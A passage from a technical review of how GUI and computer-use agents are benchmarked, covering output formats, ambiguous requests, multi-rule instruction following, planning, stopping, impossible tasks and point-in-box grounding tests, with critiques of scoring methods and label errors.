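Format errors can stop an agent completely. In Ran and colleagues' tests of AppAgent, stray characters in the agent's output often kept its own software from reading the action, and the run stalled. They suggest structured output, which restricts the model to text that fits a declared pattern. Tool calling has a similar purpose and has the model fill in the fields of a named function, such as the position for a click, instead of writing out a command.

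When the software enforces the required action format, the model can't produce a malformed action, so a format score measures nothing about the model. Recent evaluations often use such interfaces. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) covers eleven models and uses each one's official prompting and tool-calling setup where one exists.

Plain-text formats are still in use, though. The prompt in *MobiBench* (2025), another phone benchmark, requires a single JSON object and no other text. A format test is still worthwhile for agents prompted this way and for small specialized models. A research team that tested the phone model AutoGLM in 2026 had to use its official software because the model couldn't follow the instructions in their general-purpose software.

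An action can also be in a permitted format and still be wrong. "Click [7]" is valid even if the user has forbidden the agent to click element 7. A pattern that defines valid clicks can't enforce a rule such as "ask before deleting anything", so tests of instruction following now have to focus on rules about behavior.

### Incomplete and ambiguous requests

Sphinx's goal questions assume that the request settles the answer. Real users leave things out, and an agent that understands the goal should notice what is missing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, tested this with 240 tasks in 25 phone apps. They started from a full list of what the user wants, then wrote requests at four levels of clarity:

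| Level | What the request contains | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | The goal, every requirement and the steps | Open the McDonald's app, search for the Filet-O-Fish Meal, choose a medium Coke Zero, open Customize, choose no ice, and pay |
| Standard | The goal and every requirement | Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | The main item, with some requirements missing | Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal |
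| Ambiguous | A general wish, without the main item | Order a hamburger meal |

GPT-5 plays a simulated user who knows the full list of requirements. At the last two levels, it answers questions about missing requirements, but at the first two it tells the agent to decide for itself. To guard against lucky guesses, anything the request may leave out must differ from the app's default. For example, if the app would add a regular Coke, the user wants Coke Zero, so an agent that accepts the defaults fails.

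AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, an agent that can ask questions and here ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, completed 26.2% of the incomplete tasks. The researchers then switched off its ability to ask questions and reran those it had completed, and it failed them all. This suggests that the tasks require asking questions, though some of the failures could be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers didn't repeat the tasks with questions still on.

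AutoGLM scored zero, and Sun and colleagues describe it as unwilling to interact, but the software they ran it in gave it no way to ask questions. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about its understanding than the scores of models that could ask. Of those, UI-TARS-7B obtained an average of 12.0% of the missing details through valid questions, Qwen-3-VL-8B obtained 2.4%, and Fairy did best with 17.7%.

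Without a rule like AmbiBench's, a benchmark can count a correct guess as a success. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which a computer-use agent has to work out which item on a website the user means. The researchers reviewed the successful runs to see what each agent knew when it chose. The model Terra succeeded 23 times, but in 20 of those runs at least two items still fitted the request. The same was true of 18 of Gemini's 21 successes and 17 of Doubao's 20. Even if all five of Terra's failures were wrong guesses, it guessed right in 20 of 25 cases, so the intended item must often have been the obvious one.

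The test also needs clear requests, because an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on the vague ones. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports two measures for the agent it trained to ask. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially on the second measure. *MobileWorld* (2025), a phone benchmark, also accounts for needless questions in its interaction score.

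Matched pairs of clear and incomplete requests are easy to make. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) starts with clear shopping requests and removes words such as "black" and "leather", leaving the product type and price limit. Each request has a label showing whether it is incomplete, and therefore whether the agent should ask for clarification.

Some vague requests don't require a clarifying question because the user would accept many answers, as with a request for ideas for a weekend with the children. For these, *AndroidDaily* (2026) uses a written guideline for each task that lists what the result must include and what the agent must not do. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) covers contradictory requests, where the agent should recognize that the task is infeasible and stop.

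### Do newer models handle gaps better?

The agents in AmbiBench used small or older models, so their low scores may not hold for current ones. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four agent programs. Its 48 tasks involve files and command-line tools instead of screens. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules are ambiguous or missing.

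| Version of the task | Work completed | Rules obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the rules were withheld, agents still had to obey them, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. Agents that asked for help received no reply, so those that sensibly asked about a missing goal usually failed.

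To allow for this, whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same agent's average on the complete version. This raised success on tasks with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would recover everything the agent needed. The agents still fell far short of 76.5%, largely because they seldom asked. Three of the four agent programs asked in only 8.5–10.7% of the incomplete and ambiguous runs, and the fourth asked in 26.6%.

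The choice of program affected the asking rate more than the choice of model did, so a low rate isn't necessarily a weakness of the model. The evaluator should try the same model in a second program before retraining it. Performance on clear requests is also a poor guide to performance on vague ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Luna had the highest success on the complete tasks, but on average over the other six versions, Sol came fourth and Luna came last.

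### Obeying several rules at once

An agent's instructions usually contain many rules, and breaking one can spoil the result. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules, on things such as format, content and tool use. The best model, o1-mini, followed 59.8% of the individual rules. No model followed every rule in more than 27.2% of the instructions.

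The test also shows that evaluators can't rely on a general instruction-following score. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval, a widely used test with short prompts, but obeyed only 58.5% of the rules in this test. Rules that apply only under certain conditions were especially hard, with success rates of 24–42%. The tested models are now old, and each gave a single response instead of carrying out a task.

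Newer models still struggle when the rules are awkward or numerous enough. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, gave chat models one to three formatting rules during a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, obeying all of them in 48.4% of the tasks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, raised the number of simultaneous rules from one to twelve. The strongest of 15 models fell below 50% at seven rules, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 160 rules, in which almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80.

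Calculating the joint score from the score for a single rule can give a badly wrong result. If GPT-4o's failures in AGENTIF were independent, its chance of obeying 11.9 rules would be 0.585^11.9, or about 0.2%, but it followed 26.4% of the instructions in full. The failures must cluster in certain instructions, partly because some have more rules than others. Evaluators should therefore report both the share of rules obeyed and the share of tasks with no violation.

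For agents that carry out tasks, the score also has to include whether they complete the tasks. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) gave web agents policies such as asking for consent before deleting a record. Three agents based on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with the most policies, while the overall completion rate hardly changed.

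More recent agents seem much better at obeying explicit rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use tools in customer-management software. The agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that had at least one, and most failures came from leaving out required work. In the complete version of AM-Bench's tasks, more than 99% of the runs that finished the work also obeyed the rules. When the rules were ambiguous, over half of the finished runs broke one.

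These results are consistent with the low scores in chat, because a prohibition often requires only that the agent leave something alone, while a formatting rule may require it to count words throughout an answer. Neither of the newer agent tests involves operating a screen, so agents that work from screenshots may do worse.

An agent can also obey a prohibition only because it made too little progress to break it. One of the agents in ST-WebAgentBench, WebVoyager, completed 12.8% of its tasks, and 10.3% without violating a policy. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap to the agent seldom reaching a point where a policy applied. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, handles such cases sensibly by marking each rule as passed, failed or not applicable, according to what happened in the run. An agent that never reached the delete button would then get no credit for following a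 rule to ask before deleting.

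## Testing planning

Knowing when to stop is the easiest planning skill to test because the correct answer is a single word. The steps are harder to grade, since most tasks have several workable plans.

### Knowing when to stop

In Sphinx's planning test, the correct answer is "continue" for 1,190 of the 1,434 items and "stop" for the other 244. A model that always answers "continue" therefore gets 83.0% of the items right without recognizing the end of a single task.

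To expose such habits, Ran and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two answers and the share of tasks on which a model got every item right. The table also includes overall accuracy, derived from their figures.

| Model and input | "Continue" items right | "Stop" items right | Overall accuracy | Tasks right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "continue" | 100% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Llama3.2-11B, text | 99.1% | 4.5% | 83% | 4.5% |
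| GPT-4-Turbo, screenshots | 99.8% | 18.4% | 86% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o, text | 96.3% | 70.5% | 92% | 57.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus, screenshots | 9.2% | 96.7% | 24% | 0.8% |

These models are old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but they show how misleading overall accuracy can be. Llama3.2-11B was no more accurate overall than a program that always prints "continue". Qwen-VL-Plus had the opposite bias and chose to stop in almost every case.

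GPT-4o's results with text input also show how the columns fit together. A task has an average of 1,190/244 = 4.88 "continue" items and one "stop" item. If errors on different items were independent, GPT-4o would get a whole task right with probability

0.963^4.88 × 0.705 ≈ 0.83 × 0.705 ≈ 0.59

The observed figure was 57.8%. The same calculation comes within about three percentage points of the observed figure for all 15 combinations of model and input in the study, so the share of tasks right throughout adds little information beyond the two accuracies. It is still worth reporting because it is much closer than 92% to what a user would notice.

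The calculation also shows that mistakes on "stop" items lowered GPT-4o's score more than mistakes on "continue" items. It would have got about 83% of tasks right with no mistakes on "stop" items, compared with 70.5% with none on "continue" items.

An agent can fail a task it has already completed if it doesn't stop. In one Sphinx run, AppAgent had to open the politics category in the ABC News app. It opened the category but then tapped a news article, and the verifier marked the task as failed.

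Sphinx's items come from successful attempts, so the last screen always shows a correct result, and many of the earlier screens are obviously unfinished. A harder test would include near misses, such as a completed form that the agent hasn't submitted, and screens where the agent has gone a step too far and needs to undo something. Neither "continue" nor "stop" describes that second case well.

Even a harder version wouldn't test whether a model can choose and order steps, pick between tools, try another approach after a failure, or recognize that a task is impossible.

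### Writing plans and coping with broken tools

Agent Planning Benchmark, released in June 2026, covers much of what Sphinx leaves out. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models on 4,209 cases in five settings. The models write plans as sequences of tool calls, which are not executed.

| Setting | What the model receives | Good answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | A request and a list of tools | A complete plan with its tool calls in order | 1,109 |
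| Next step | A request, the tools, and the steps and results so far | The next one to three steps | 900 |
| Extra tools | One of the cases above with 2–10 irrelevant tools added | An answer that ignores them | 1,500 |
| Broken tool | A next-step case in which an important tool has just failed | A substitute tool or another workable route | 300 |
| Unsolvable task | A whole-plan case that lacks something essential | A refusal or, if information is missing, a question | 400 |

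Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each answer was correct and labeled the errors, such as a missing prerequisite or a broken constraint. Only 100 of the 1,109 whole-plan cases come from a computer-use dataset. Most of the others involve tools such as search engines, calculators and document software, so the scores measure planning with tools in general more than planning on a screen.

The researchers compared whole plans with next steps using the same 300 underlying samples. On average, the models got 42.3% of the whole plans right and 76.1% of the next steps. The gap was 5.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 53.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30B. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of planning everything in advance without feedback.

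That explanation is plausible, but the two scores aren't on the same scale. GPT-5 was right on 87.3% of single next steps, 77.7% of two-step answers and 67.3% of three-step answers, which is close to what independent errors would produce. Whole plans average about 12.5 steps, so at the same error rate GPT-5 would get about 18% of them right, yet it got 80.0%. Different grading rules probably explain much of the gap. Under the grading instructions, any doubt about a next step counts as an error, while a whole plan is judged on whether it would solve the task.

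Adding irrelevant tools lowered scores more on whole plans than on next steps. GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans and from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps. Some of the plans marked wrong may still have worked, though, because the judge had to reject any plan that used an added tool.

In the broken-tool cases, an error message replaces a tool's result, and the tool list includes a substitute with a different name. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of cases and GPT-4o in only 42.3%, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a weakness in GPT-4o. But GPT-4o found another reasonable route in a further 46.3%, which the benchmark's own grading rules also count as correct. By that standard, GPT-4o recovered in 88.6% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in about a quarter of cases.

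Trying again often makes sense on a real computer, because a slow application may respond the second time. A test should therefore include both temporary and permanent failures, and the screen should give the agent some way to tell them apart.

### Recognizing impossible tasks

Sun and colleagues created the 400 unsolvable cases by altering 100 solvable ones in four ways. They added a requirement that nothing could satisfy, made the request depend on private information, removed essential tools, or withheld the image. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model correctly declined to go ahead.

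| Model | Impossible requirement | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61 | 10 | 2 | 44 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 12 models at noticing missing information and the worst at noticing a missing image, a difference that a single refusal score would hide. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so differences of less than about ten points mean little, but many are far larger.

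As with clarifying questions, the test needs a control, because a model that refused every request would score 100 in all four columns. The 100 original tasks would work well, since they differ from the impossible versions only in the missing element. An evaluator could then report how often a model refuses the impossible tasks and how often it wrongly refuses the solvable ones.

The benchmark's standard whole-plan prompt includes an instruction to assume that the request is solvable. If that instruction remained in the unsolvable cases, it would have discouraged the model from correctly answering that the request can't be solved.

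Making a task impossible is also hard. In one missing-tool case, the agent has to find a nearby pizza place on Google Maps without a click tool, but it can still type, press keys, drag and scroll. It might complete the task by reaching the search box from the keyboard. Before labeling a task impossible, a person should try to complete it with the remaining tools. A refusal before work starts also doesn't show whether the agent would persist with a subgoal it can't achieve in the middle of a run.

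### Breaking a plan into separate skills

*StepBench*, from October 2026, divides planning more finely. Its five tasks use the same 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow, so a difference between two scores can't come from different subject matter. The researchers tested 12 models in 14 configurations, some with different reasoning settings. Each configuration also wrote full plans, which an LLM judge checked for errors serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal.

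| Task | What the model does | Best score | Correlation with valid full plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | Picks the final step from four options | 78.8% | 0.95 |
| Missing step | Picks the step that fills a gap from four options | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Wrong step | Finds a step taken from another procedure | 71.1% | 0.93 |
| Ordering | Restores shuffled steps to their original order | 63.0% | 0.96 |
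| Next step | Writes the next step | 79.7% | 0.89 |

The correlations compare rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that the configurations came in the same order on both measures. The first four tasks don't need a judge, so they are an inexpensive way to predict which models will write better plans. They are weaker evidence about what makes a plan good, because the configurations range from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost any test of general ability would correlate with plan quality over such a range. With only 14 data points, the difference between 0.96 and 0.85 isn't a good reason to prefer the ordering task to the missing-step task.

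The exceptions are more useful for diagnosis. Command A and Qwen3 14B had similar full-plan scores but differed by 34 points on missing steps. Two versions of Qwen3 4B found wrong steps about equally often (49.7% and 49.9%), but the original wrote valid full plans only 11.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the later Instruct version.

Neither contrast proves that a planning skill is missing. Qwen3 14B scored 24.9% on missing steps, about what random guessing would produce with four options. A model that writes valid plans two-thirds of the time can presumably identify some missing steps, so the prompt or the answer format may have caused the low score. The original Qwen3 4B wrote an acceptable next step 64.1% of the time, so its poor results on full plans may also have a cause other than weak planning. Reading a few dozen answers from each model would be the obvious next check.

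Some models may also remember wikiHow articles from their training. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on 214 procedures published in 2026. After they adjusted for category and length, average scores fell by at most 1.4 points on the first three tasks, but by 8.3 points on ordering and 16.2 on full plans. Memory may have helped with the older procedures, although the two collections differ in other ways.

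### Seeing what an action changed

An agent can't reliably choose its next action if it can't tell what its last one did. Desktop-Delta Bench, from July 2026, tests whether models can tell what an action did, using screenshots from recorded work on a Linux desktop. Pillai and colleagues gave eight models two kinds of problem.

In the 463 ordering problems, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model has to reject it and order the other two. The model isn't told whether a problem includes a decoy. In the 1,550 action problems, the model sees the screen just before and just after one action. It has to identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command and supply the details, such as where a click landed.

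The models had difficulty putting the screenshots in order. The best exact scores were 65.1% without a decoy and 65.7% with one, both from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the decoy in 97.1% of cases but got the full answer right in only 51.4%. When it identified the decoy, it ordered the other two screenshots correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Such an agent could recognize that a window belongs to another job but still mistake an old version of its own document for the current one.

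GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 had a simpler problem. Between 38% and 46% of their wrong answers repeated the order in which the screenshots appeared. Pillai and colleagues balanced the order across the test, so a model could not score highly by repeating it.

On the action problems, models recognized clicks much better than other actions. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best overall, with an F1 score of 0.96 for clicks, 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for key commands. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an action or reports one that didn't happen. Even Gemini 3.6 Flash named the exact keys in only 46.4% of the key-command problems.

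These figures don't measure how often agents misjudge their own actions. An agent knows which keys it pressed and needs to know whether they had the intended effect. A closer test would give the model the action, its purpose and both screens, and have it judge whether the action worked. The scores also use the best result from up to three retries, so a model's first attempt could be worse.

### When many plans are valid

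Suppose the request is to create a calendar event with a title, a date, a place and a guest. The agent opens the form, fills in the four fields in any order, and saves, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid plans. A test that compares answers with one recorded plan would mark 23 of them wrong, and a model that chose among the valid orders at random would score about 4%.

GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of only 63.0% of the procedures in *StepBench*, and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Yet the judge accepted 92.1% of the full plans it wrote, so the ordering score must count some workable orders as wrong. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun and colleagues compared 267 correct answers with the reference solutions and found that 54 of them, about a fifth, took a different route. Exact matching would have rejected those answers.

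One remedy is to discard ambiguous items. For Desktop-Delta Bench, Pillai and colleagues had a second person review every item and kept only those with one defensible answer. This review removed 14 of 477 ordering problems but 1,182 of 2,732 action problems. The remaining answers are easier to trust, but the test no longer covers the unclear situations in which an agent most needs good judgment.

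Another remedy is to record several reference plans. This works well when there are only a few routes, such as a menu and a keyboard shortcut. But someone has to record each route and update it when the software changes, and the calendar task alone would need 24 recordings.

When the order of steps is flexible, checking constraints is simpler than listing every valid plan. For the calendar task, the evaluator could require that the form opens first, all four fields receive the right values, and saving comes last. This one set of rules accepts all 24 plans. Sphinx grades full runs this way. Ran and colleagues wrote checks for each task by hand, such as whether a certain action occurred or which page was open at the end. The checks can require events to occur in a given order, one immediately after another, or at any point in the run.

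The main drawbacks are the time it takes to write the rules and the risk that an unnecessary rule will reject a good plan nobody anticipated. But requiring a strict path is sometimes right, as in Sphinx's WeChat tests, where the route is part of what the engineers are testing.

An LLM judge requires less work per task and can accept a plan that nobody anticipated. In one *StepBench* example, the goal was to check how long a Linux computer had been running. The reference used the command "uptime -p", and the judge accepted the model's plan without "-p", which changes only how the result looks. It rejected another plan that reached the right menu in Zoom but chose a replacement background when the user wanted to blur the existing one.

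Judges still need reference plans to work well. Sun and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of 720 answers when it had a reference plan and 80.8% when it didn't. With a reference, it agreed on 98.1% of the 213 correct answers that followed the reference route and 92.6% of the 54 that took a different one. The gap may reflect a bias towards the reference route, but the judge made only four mistakes in each group.

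The judge, Gemini, was also more lenient with weak models. It accepted 40.0% of the answers from InternVL3.5-30B and 85.0% of those from GPT-5, while people accepted 31.7% and 86.7%. The gap between the two models was therefore 45 points when Gemini judged the answers and 55 when people did.

An evaluator can't always correct for such errors with a formula. The small judge that scored the plans in *StepBench* accepted 84.8% of the plans that people considered sound and 19.8% of those they considered flawed. If v is the true share of sound plans, the expected score is

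0.848v + 0.198(1 − v)

That expression can't go above 84.8% or below 19.8%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% and the original Qwen3 4B scored 11.2%. The judge's error rates must vary between models, or the 200 plans used to estimate them were too few. People should therefore check a sample of plans from every model in the comparison.

Evaluators can run a plan instead of comparing it with a reference. The web agent SeeAct, for instance, did better on live websites than when evaluators compared its actions with recorded paths. But running a plan requires a working environment that the evaluator can reset, and the result also depends on the agent's other capabilities, so a sound plan can fail because of one bad click.

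Sun and colleagues reduced that problem by running plans in two test environments where agents call tools instead of using a screen. Each model wrote a plan and revised it once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-4o in the ToolSandbox environment, the share of plans judged correct rose from 61.5% to 84.5%, but the score for how closely execution matched the expected course of the task rose only from 79.2% to 83.3%. Plans also improved more than execution in the other five combinations of model and environment.

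Better plans led to better runs, but the improvement was much smaller than expected from the plan scores. Gemini 3 Pro is also the benchmark's main judge, so some revisions may have suited its standards without making the plan more likely to work. An evaluator who can't run every plan should at least run a random sample of those that passed and report how many failed.

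## Testing grounding

A grounding test gives the model the screen and a one-step instruction, so the model doesn't have to plan. The model answers with a point, which is correct if it falls inside a box around the target.

### The point-in-box test

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-360°*, a benchmark for Microsoft Office programs, write the score as

Acc = (1/N) × Σ 1{ĉᵢ ∈ bᵢ}

Here N is the number of items, ĉᵢ is the point the model predicts for item i, and bᵢ is the box around the target. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the point is inside the box and 0 if it isn't, so the score is the share of hits. An invented test with four items might go like this:

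| Target | Box (pixels across, pixels down) | Predicted point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save button | 300–340, 540–560 | (322, 551) | 1 |
| Search icon | 900–924, 40–64 | (926, 52) | 0 |
| File menu | 10–50, 0–24 | (31, 12) | 1 |
| Close button | 1000–1020, 0–20 | (412, 388) | 0 |

The accuracy is 2/4, or 50%. The model found the search icon but clicked two pixels too far right, while it missed the close button by hundreds of pixels. Recording the distance from each click to the box would help distinguish these two problems.

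Small scoring conventions also matter. The scoring script used in *Bel* (2026) requires the point to be strictly inside the box but does not check the name of the action, so a double-click in the right place would pass as a click. Sphinx also requires the right action.

Grading clicks against a single box can also reject a click that would have worked, such as one on the words next to a checkbox. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) therefore grades a click by its effect. The paper cites an estimate that at most 6% of clicks on the wrong element are valid alternatives, so the problem may be small.

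### Choosing the input, the wording and the target size

The biggest choice in testing grounding is what input to give the model. It usually picks a numbered element from a list when given accessibility text, but has to find the target and work out its coordinates when given only a screenshot.

Sphinx's results show how much this mattered for older models. To make the items, Ran and colleagues took the individual actions from their recorded tasks, marked each target with a box on the screenshot, and had GPT-4o write a one-line instruction. They removed 21 of the resulting 478 items because of problems such as unclear screenshots, which left 457. They also rewrote 37 instructions and corrected 74 boxes, some of which surrounded a small piece of text instead of the whole button.

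| Model | Text, raw | Text, repaired | Screenshots, raw | Screenshots, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.7% | 85.1% | 44.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama3.2-11B | 0.2% | 68.5% | 5.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2% | 66.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 4.6% | 32.4% | 3.3% | 12.3% |

The repaired columns give the scores after DeepSeek-V2 fixed the format of the answers. The small Llama3-8B, using text and with its answers repaired, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o using screenshots. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it wrote most of the instructions.

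Ran and colleagues' conclusion that agents should rely mainly on text is out of date, since Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified without accessibility text. Text also often leaves out what an image shows, and in Sphinx it sometimes didn't mark a button as clickable.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, took 564 screen elements that already had an instruction, had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in three other ways, and checked by hand that the new versions were equivalent. Qwen3-VL-4B found 73.4% of the elements with at least one of the four wordings but only 56.0% with all four, so the result changed between wordings for about one element in six. Some of that variation could be ordinary variation between runs, but a test with one wording per target would miss it completely.

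An instruction can also require knowledge that has little to do with locating things. "Click the dodge tool" is hard for anyone who doesn't know what Photoshop's dodge icon looks like. An instruction meant to measure grounding alone should describe the icon.

A target's size in pixels depends on the resolution of the screenshot. Targets in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of professional software, cover 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, a square target covering 0.07% is about 76 pixels wide. If the agent's software scales the screenshot down to 1,568 pixels across before the model sees it, the target shrinks to about 31 pixels.

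### From ScreenSpot to ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot (2024) made screenshots the standard way to run the test. It has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro followed in 2025 with 1,581 items from 23 professional applications, such as design and engineering programs.

At first, general models failed almost every task in ScreenSpot-Pro. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 0.8%. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 93.17% by September 2026. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its own 27-billion-parameter model 79.1%, the highest score in its comparison among models built specifically for operating screens.

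Some of the progress comes from giving the model a closer view of the target. *MHVF* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 87.9% with software that crops the screenshot in stages until the target is large. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*, a similar method raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in office software from 35.8% to 67.9%. Because the model didn't change, much of its original weakness was in how it viewed the screen. An evaluator should test with the same cropping and resizing that the real agent will use, and report both.

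ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, has little room left to measure improvement. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.88% on it, which leaves about 27 errors. The same model scored 86.70% on OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, so its high score on ScreenSpot-v2 doesn't mean it can find everything on a screen.

### Errors in the labels

When scores get this high, mistakes in the benchmark start to matter. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*OS-ATLAS*, 2024) found wrong bounding boxes and ambiguous instructions in ScreenSpot while studying their model's errors, and corrected them to make ScreenSpot-v2. *Right Click, Wrong Box* puts the share of relabeled items at 11.3%, or about 144 of the 1,272.

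Other grounding benchmarks also have labeling faults like those in ScreenSpot. For *VenusBench-GD* (2025), annotators checked 500 items from each of six grounding benchmarks without knowing which benchmark an item came from. In all six, the most common fault was a bounding box that was too large or too small. The paper also cites a separate estimate that about 23.3% of samples in existing grounding datasets have labeling problems.

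A score of 93% would be almost impossible if nearly a quarter of ScreenSpot-Pro's labels were badly wrong. Either the benchmark has fewer flawed labels than most, or many of the flaws are too small to change the result. In a day, one person could review the roughly 108 items that GPT-6 Astra got wrong and find out how many were the model's mistakes rather than labeling errors.

Some errors are hard to assign to either the label or the model. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) examined an earlier model's mistakes on ScreenSpot-Pro and attributed 30.7% of them to what it calls "planning omissions". In one example, the model clicked a text field's label instead of the field. It had found the right part of the screen but needed some common sense about where a click would work.

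*GUI-Primitives* (2026) describes a check that is easy to copy. Five people judged whether each instruction was unambiguous on its screenshot, and the researchers kept only the items that at least three of them judged unambiguous. This removed 11 of 196 items.

### PointerBench and very small targets

Most grounding benchmarks ask for buttons, icons and menus. Office work also involves placing a cursor between two letters or catching the thin line between two spreadsheet columns. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, released in October, tested such targets with 1,500 items in three equal parts:

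- The spreadsheet part covers cells, headers, edges, corners and the handles for resizing rows and columns.
- The text part covers words, single characters, punctuation, cursor positions and whole regions of text, in six languages.
- The professional part covers icons, text and other controls in generated versions of 100 applications, with five items for each.

The researchers generated the spreadsheets and documents with code, so they know the exact position of every target. All the screenshots are 1024 × 768 pixels.

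For 134 of the text items, the model has to draw a box instead of choosing a point. Two measures decide whether the box is good enough:

coverage = area of overlap / area of the target

precision = area of overlap / area of the predicted box

Coverage must be at least 0.90 and precision at least 0.70. Suppose the target is a phrase 100 pixels wide and 20 high. A box of the same height that contains the phrase and extends 30 pixels past it has coverage of 1 and precision of 2,000/2,600 = 0.77, so it passes. A box that cuts off the last 15 pixels has coverage of 0.85 and fails. The rule is sensible for selecting text because losing the end of a phrase usually does more harm than including an extra space.

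| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
| GTA1-32B | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 66.0% | 19.4% | 67.4% | 50.9% |

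The last four are specialist systems for locating things on screens. MVP combines a model's answers from several views of the same screenshot. The three general models are practically tied on spreadsheets and professional software, but Fable leads Sol by 16 points on text. Among the specialists, OpenCUA-32B leads GTA1-32B by one point on spreadsheets but trails it by 10 points on text.

Dividing the text items by target shows where the difficulty is:

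| Target | Items | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 112 | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Single character | 27 | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% | 18.5% |
| Punctuation mark | 23 | 78.3% | 39.1% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Cursor position | 187 | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% | 34.2% |
| Text in a control | 17 | 82.4% | 82.4% | 100.0% | 76.5% |
| Region (box) | 134 | 56.0% | 50.7% | 30.6% | 0.0% |

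The rows for characters, punctuation and controls have too few items for close comparisons. The rows for words and cursor positions are more reliable, and every model in the table does much worse on cursor positions than on words.

The score for regions is zero because most of the specialists can return only a point, so they automatically fail all 134 box items. On the other 366 items, Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP got 46.4% right and Fable 74.6%. Fable is still far ahead, but the overall text scores of 34.0% and 69.6% understate the specialist's ability to find text.

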